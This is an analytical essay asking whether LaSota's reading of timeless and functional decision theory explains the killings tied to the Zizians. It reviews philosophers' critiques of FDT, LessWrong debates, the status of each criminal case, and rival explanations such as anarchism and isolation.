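Yudkowsky wants to keep deterrence while refusing to give in to threats, so he needs a way to tell them apart. One reader joked that the label depends on who is acting: I deter, you escalate, they blackmail. The usual answer is that deterrence protects a fair outcome while a threat extracts an unfair one, but people in conflict rarely agree about what is fair. Suppose a silk merchant meets four highwaymen in turn, each of whom can burn the silk and considers an even split fair. If the merchant agrees each time, he arrives with a sixteenth of his goods. He and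 the highwaymen could each sincerely believe that the other side was making the threats. LaSota drew the line where very few others would, counting even a lawsuit as violence.

### Philosophers' objections to FDT

Some philosophers think the theory is already wrong to recommend refusing threats. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) and thought it might be publishable after revision. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that the theory gives "insane recommendations" in cases such as blackmail. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz writes that they should of course pay, but FDT recommends accepting ruin.

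William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the critique of FDT on LessWrong, gives a similar example in which a person must choose between two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb on the left because she predicted that the person would take the right box, and she left a note explaining this. FDT recommends taking the left box despite the bomb, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks FDT may describe the kind of agent one should want to be, but confuses that with which act is rational. Parfit made the same distinction when he said it was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational to act as it made him act.

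Defenders reply that they already know refusing looks terrible from inside the situation. One of them supposes that the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them. Someone who receives a letter might then be the simulation, and refusing would keep the real person from ever getting one. Even a CDT agent who cared about the real person would refuse for that reason. The defender sees no reason for the right choice to change if the blackmailer predicts equally well by some other method.

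Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in a leading academic journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*. Their paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", takes its title from a story about a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has predicted which city he will be in, and the man can stay or flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent can't settle on either city, because as soon as he leans towards one, he has evidence that Death will be there and a reason to choose the other. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she decides to go, so she stays at home and avoids the journey. Following FDT in this case means avoiding a struggle that would take effort without changing the outcome.

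If Schwarz and MacAskill are right, the theory is partly to blame, because people learn from it to accept disaster for the sake of a policy that has already failed, as LaSota did. Levinstein and Soares hold that accepting disaster can be rational, but only when someone's accurate prediction depends on it. Neither view supports fighting people who aren't making such predictions.

### Responses to LaSota's version

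Almost none of this argument was about LaSota. Soares and the academic decision theorists don't appear to have published anything on her reading, so their disagreement with her is mostly implied. Yudkowsky's remarks to Beam were about the rationalists' tolerance of strange people, not decision theory.

Yudkowsky does seem to have addressed Ziz's reading elsewhere. A commenter in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion from 2025, credited him with identifying "a crucial thing Ziz got wrong about decision theory". Someone replying to Yudkowsky guessed that the error arises in extreme states of fear, when people may picture others very vividly, using themselves as the template, and so come to believe that others are modelling them just as closely. They would then see far more subjunctive dependence than exists. The person who suggested this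 called part of it very speculative. Another commenter doubted that it was common and wasn't sure what the strength of subjunctive dependence means.

An earlier LessWrong argument dealt more directly with LaSota's view. One participant thought she had misunderstood decision theory as "retaliate aggressively all the time". Another called that a strawman but agreed that she rejected the causal test of retaliating only if it will improve matters. According to this second participant, she favoured retaliation even when it made things worse, as long as others could predict it well enough that the occasion would never arise.

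The second commenter's evidence was LaSota's account of a conflict with a roommate she described as abusive. She wrote that she felt obliged not to let him profit from driving her out of her home. She and others reported him to the authorities, and she considered destroying his car's engine but decided against it. The episode supports the claim that she felt bound to retaliate, but it is a poor example of deterrence. Until she published the story, she gave him no further sign that she was responsible, so he could not have learned from it. She also offered no reason to think he had been predicting her.

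The first participant replied that people of ordinary intelligence already behave more like these theories recommend than like CDT agents. The participant added that people who think the theories call for behaviour radically different from that of ordinary people have usually misunderstood them, and gave the Zizians as an example. This fits the cases above fairly well. Most people keep promises to strangers and resent extortion without having heard of TDT, and they stop resisting when resistance is hopeless.

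Another objection, from a commenter in the 2025 thread, is that decision theory doesn't tell people what to value, and a rule to escalate every conflict couldn't single out the people nearby. Someone who cared mainly about animals and applied the rule consistently would look for the conflict where their effort did the most good, which would be unlikely to be a quarrel with a landlord.

LessWrong users also disagreed about whether a theory is to blame for what people do after misreading it. One argued that LaSota's "corrupted brand" of TDT discredits the original no more than the self-help author Deepak Chopra discredits quantum mechanics. Another replied that people will inevitably misread theories sometimes, and that mistakes made by following a theory may be more catastrophic than mistakes made from habit and imitation. If so, that is a reason to be wary of living by theory at all, and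 especially by FDT, which nobody has fully formalised. When an admirer said LaSota had "done the math", a LessWrong user replied that the mathematics for real conflicts between people doesn't yet exist.

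## How far the reading explains the violence

LaSota's reading of TDT could have caused deaths even though the theory does not support always escalating. Showing that it did would require evidence that the people responsible for a death held that reading and acted on it. Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025 in events that investigators have tied to LaSota's associates. Prosecutors have charged five people with murder over five of the deaths. The sixth death was a shooting by a Border Patrol agent. No prosecutor has charged LaSota with killing anyone.

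| Who died | Whom prosecutors accuse of murder | Latest step in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, November 2022 | Two people who allegedly attacked Curtis Lind, the man who shot her | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder charges filed on June 24, 2026 |
| Curtis Lind, January 2025 | A 22-year-old data scientist | Murder charge filed in January 2025 |
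| David Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Not-guilty pleas; prosecutors seek the death penalty; pretrial hearings resumed in September 2026 |

### The protest and the landlord

Police arrested four people, including LaSota and Borhanian, at the CFAR reunion in November 2019. A 911 call had led officers to believe the protesters were armed. The protesters were unarmed, and a supposed fifth protester with a hatchet was a maintenance worker. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of making a false report. They also sued Sonoma County in federal court for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but the court dismissed the case.

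LaSota worked out much of her thinking about blackmail and retaliation in her quarrel with CFAR and MIRI, and she believed both had done serious wrong. If the group had a rule of always escalating, it should have shown in that quarrel. But she and her associates responded with blog posts, a protest and a lawsuit, and nobody from either organisation was among the six who died.

The first death came out of a dispute over rent. Lind had let some of the group move into trailers and converted trucks on a lot he owned in Vallejo, California. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying him and put locks on trailers meant for other tenants. He sued for the back rent. One of the group allegedly brandished a knife at him, and he started carrying a pistol.

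By Lind's account, his tenants called him in to fix a water leak on November 15, 2022, and a group of them attacked him. He had about 50 puncture wounds, lost the sight of one eye and was left with a sword through his body. He shot two people, wounding one and killing Borhanian. Lind's injuries and Borhanian's death are established, but the jury is due to decide in January 2027 who attacked him and why.

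Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with Borhanian's murder under California's felony murder rule, by which people who commit certain dangerous crimes can be guilty of murder if someone dies as a result, even if they did not fire the shot. The case has moved slowly, partly because one defendant was medically unfit to stand trial. In October 2026, a judge added a charge of attempted escape against one of the accused. Police contacted LaSota during the investigation but did not arrest her for the attack.

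Of all the deaths, this one best supports the idea that LaSota's reading mattered. Both people Lind shot had been arrested with her in 2019, so they probably knew her views first-hand, and she had written that a lawsuit could count as force and justify self-defence. But tenants who owe money and may lose their home already have a motive to fight their landlord. The alleged attack also makes little sense as deterrence, because a false call about a leak would have hidden the danger from Lind. If the earlier knife was meant as a warning, it failed, because Lind responded by arming himself.

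### The Zajko killings

Richard and Rita Zajko, 72 and 69, died at their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, on December 31, 2022. Police found them two days later, both with gunshot wounds. For more than three years the authorities called their daughter a person of interest, and in June 2026 prosecutors charged her with two counts of first-degree murder. She had begun talking to LaSota in 2022, and they reportedly grew close through grief over Borhanian and a wish for justice.

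The killings of the Zajkos are the hardest to explain by a doctrine about threats. The couple lived across the country from Vallejo and were not parties to the dispute there. An explanation based on LaSota's reading would have to show what they had threatened to do and how killing them could have deterred it. Anger over Borhanian's death might explain an attack on Lind, but not one on the Zajkos.

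### January 2025

Someone stabbed Lind to death outside his property in Vallejo on January 17, 2025. Prosecutors had expected him to be an important witness against the people accused of an earlier attack on him, and they allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying.

The alleged motive, to stop Lind from testifying, requires no unusual decision theory. Killing a witness changes what happens at the trial, and a CDT agent considers consequences of that sort. LaSota's "timeless reasons" for retaliating were supposed to hold even if retaliating achieved nothing. The killer could also have wanted revenge, but the alleged motive better explains why Lind was killed more than two years after he shot Borhanian and before he could give evidence.

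The man accused of killing him later dictated a 1,500-word letter to Yudkowsky over a jail phone, saying that he was a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it. The letter connects the accused with rationalist ideas, but a former follower of Yudkowsky need not share LaSota's view of threats. The accused also appears to have applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut, which connects him personally to the next case.

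Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agent Maland stopped a car that Youngblut was driving in northern Vermont. Her passenger was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German citizen who had worked as a trader in New York. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) gives the federal account of what followed. When agents had the two get out, Youngblut allegedly drew a handgun and shot at Maland without warning. Another agent returned fire and wounded Youngblut, then killed Bauckholt after seeing her try to draw a gun.

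Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, disputes parts of the official story. According to *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), Barth wrote that officers had been watching the pair since January 14, and that a federal agent ordered Maland to make a "pretextual traffic stop", a stop whose stated reason hides the real one. He also wrote that the stop lasted 36 minutes, and that agents forcibly ordered the two out of the car shortly before the shooting. His wording leaves open who fired first.

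The case has made little progress. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that a hearing in late September 2026 was the first in more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss told the lawyers she would supervise the sharing of evidence herself, pressed them to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions, and set another hearing for November 23.

If the federal account is right, this looks more like a refusal to surrender than any of the other events do, and a commenter on LessWrong has linked LaSota's theory to resisting arrest. But the pair's behaviour over the previous week does not fit a rule of always escalating, because they avoided a fight with armed officers while carrying at least one gun themselves. Homeland Security agents and state police questioned them at a motel in Lyndonville, where staff had noticed their black tactical clothing and a gun in a holster. They said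 little, told the officers they were looking to buy property, and moved to a hotel 35 miles away.

People who badly want to avoid arrest might behave this way without any theory. The stop was also a poor case for applying timeless decision theory, because an agent who has orders to stop a car does not decide whether to stop it by predicting how its driver reasons.

### LaSota's encounters with the police

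LaSota has mostly evaded the authorities rather than escalated against them, though she would be the person most likely to live by her own doctrine. In August 2022 she faked her death in a supposed boating accident. In January 2023 police searching a Philadelphia hotel for the weapon used to kill the Zajkos found her there and arrested her. She later got out on bail, came to court once, and failed to appear in December 2023.

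Police arrested LaSota again in February 2025, with Zajko and another associate, after a landowner in rural Maryland recognised her. According to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, all three face state charges that include drug and gun offences, trespassing and hindering an officer. The court postponed their trial from early 2026 to June after Zajko fired her lawyer. Newsday reports that LaSota also faces a separate charge of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths.

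None of these charges is for attacking an officer, though prosecutors say LaSota had guns. Faking a death and skipping a court date are ways of refusing to give in, so her conduct fits a rule of never surrendering fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a rule of always escalating.

Her only federal charge is possessing firearms and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A grand jury indicted her in June 2025, and she pleaded not guilty that November. In March 2026 her lawyer, Gary Proctor, questioned whether she was competent to stand trial. CP24's *leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reported that he told the court she had equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. LaSota wanted to represent herself and objected that Proctor had a conflict of interest, according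 to the Maryland news outlet The Banner. Judge James Bredar ordered a psychiatric evaluation.

*Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on November 12, 2026, that Ziz will conduct her own defence. A judge can allow this only if the defendant is competent to stand trial, so Bredar presumably found that she was. Proctor's doubts in 2026 would in any case be poor evidence about her state of mind at the time of the killings.

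LaSota may use the trial to explain her beliefs, but the jury will have to decide only whether she had guns while she was a fugitive. The murder trials could also leave the role of LaSota's ideas unsettled, because prosecutors have to prove what the accused did and intended, but not their motive. Youngblut's case may go further, because a jury that convicts her of a capital crime can hear a great deal about her background and beliefs before it decides whether to sentence her to death.

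### What reporters and acquaintances can show

Beam and Brennan both mentioned timeless decision theory, but the Associated Press has summarised the group's beliefs without mentioning it. That summary, which The Banner repeated in November 2025, covers anarchism, radical veganism, gender identity, artificial intelligence and LaSota's theory that the two halves of a brain can have different beliefs and genders.

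A reader cannot tell from a description of the group's beliefs which of the five people accused of murder held them, or whether any of the five had them in mind.

Wikipedia's article on the Zizians goes further than Beam and says their beliefs "are rooted in" an interpretation of timeless decision theory. The footnote cites Yudkowsky's 2010 paper explaining the theory, but he wrote it years before LaSota started her blog, so it cannot show what she or her associates believed. The next sentence, which says they took the theory to require resolute opposition to blackmail and other wrongs, has no footnote of its own. The article then says this stance led to conflicts with MIRI and CFAR, citing Evan Ratliff's 2025 report in Wired.

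People who knew LaSota can say more about the ideas than about the killings. The former associate who defends her character can describe how the blog began, but their good opinion of LaSota is not evidence of what other people were thinking in Vallejo or Vermont. The commenter who brought up resisting arrest was explaining one of the killings without having witnessed it.

Gwen Danielson's history is more informative, because she was close to LaSota and knew these ideas well, yet cut ties. In their 2019 quarrel she saw that way of thinking in its most extreme form. She told Rolling Stone that she had broken off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind. No report links her to any of the killings, though in 2026 she pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges over the protest.

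A diary, message or statement in which one of the accused explained a decision to use force would be much better evidence than any of this, because it would show whether that person was thinking about deterrence and prediction or about rent, prison and grief.

### Other explanations

Anarchism gives people a more direct reason than TDT to defy landlords and police, because anarchists deny that either has legitimate authority. The group's members also saw eating meat as a severe moral wrong, which would put most of the people they met in the wrong and could have made violence easier to justify. Beliefs like these define who counts as an enemy, and a decision theory can at most guide how people treat enemies they already have.

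Politics explains the deaths of a landlord and a border agent better than it explains the deaths of the Zajkos, and concern for animals does not explain why these particular people were killed. A great many people are vegans or anarchists, and many LessWrong readers have known about TDT for years. Hardly any of them have killed anyone, so veganism, anarchism and TDT can each be only part of the cause.

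Isolation may help explain why these few people were different. A CFAR employee said LaSota recruited trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". Bauckholt reportedly stopped contacting her friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024, eight months before the shooting. People who have cut themselves off hear fewer objections to their beliefs, so isolation could have made LaSota's ideas about threats more dangerous, but it could equally have done so for her ideas about animals or the state.

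Some members also tried what they called unihemispheric sleep, in which one half of the brain is supposed to sleep while the other stays awake. In practice it was a form of sleep deprivation, and they hoped it would "jailbreak" the mind and strengthen their commitment. An anonymous rationalist blamed it for a member's suicide in 2018, while LaSota wrote that the person had not done it correctly. Lack of sleep can damage judgement, but attributing a shooting in 2025 to it would require evidence that the people involved were still depriving themselves of sleep by then.

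The earlier events also created practical motives for the later ones. The attack on Lind made him a witness, and his evidence gave someone a reason to kill him. Investigators already suspected Zajko over her parents' deaths when she allegedly bought the guns that police found after the Vermont shooting. By January 2025, several people in this circle had reasons to fear the police that did not depend on their views about decision theory.

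LaSota's ideas could have mattered most near the start, if they made the tenants in Vallejo less willing to settle when Lind sued them. Evidence about that is most likely to come out at the trial in January 2027.
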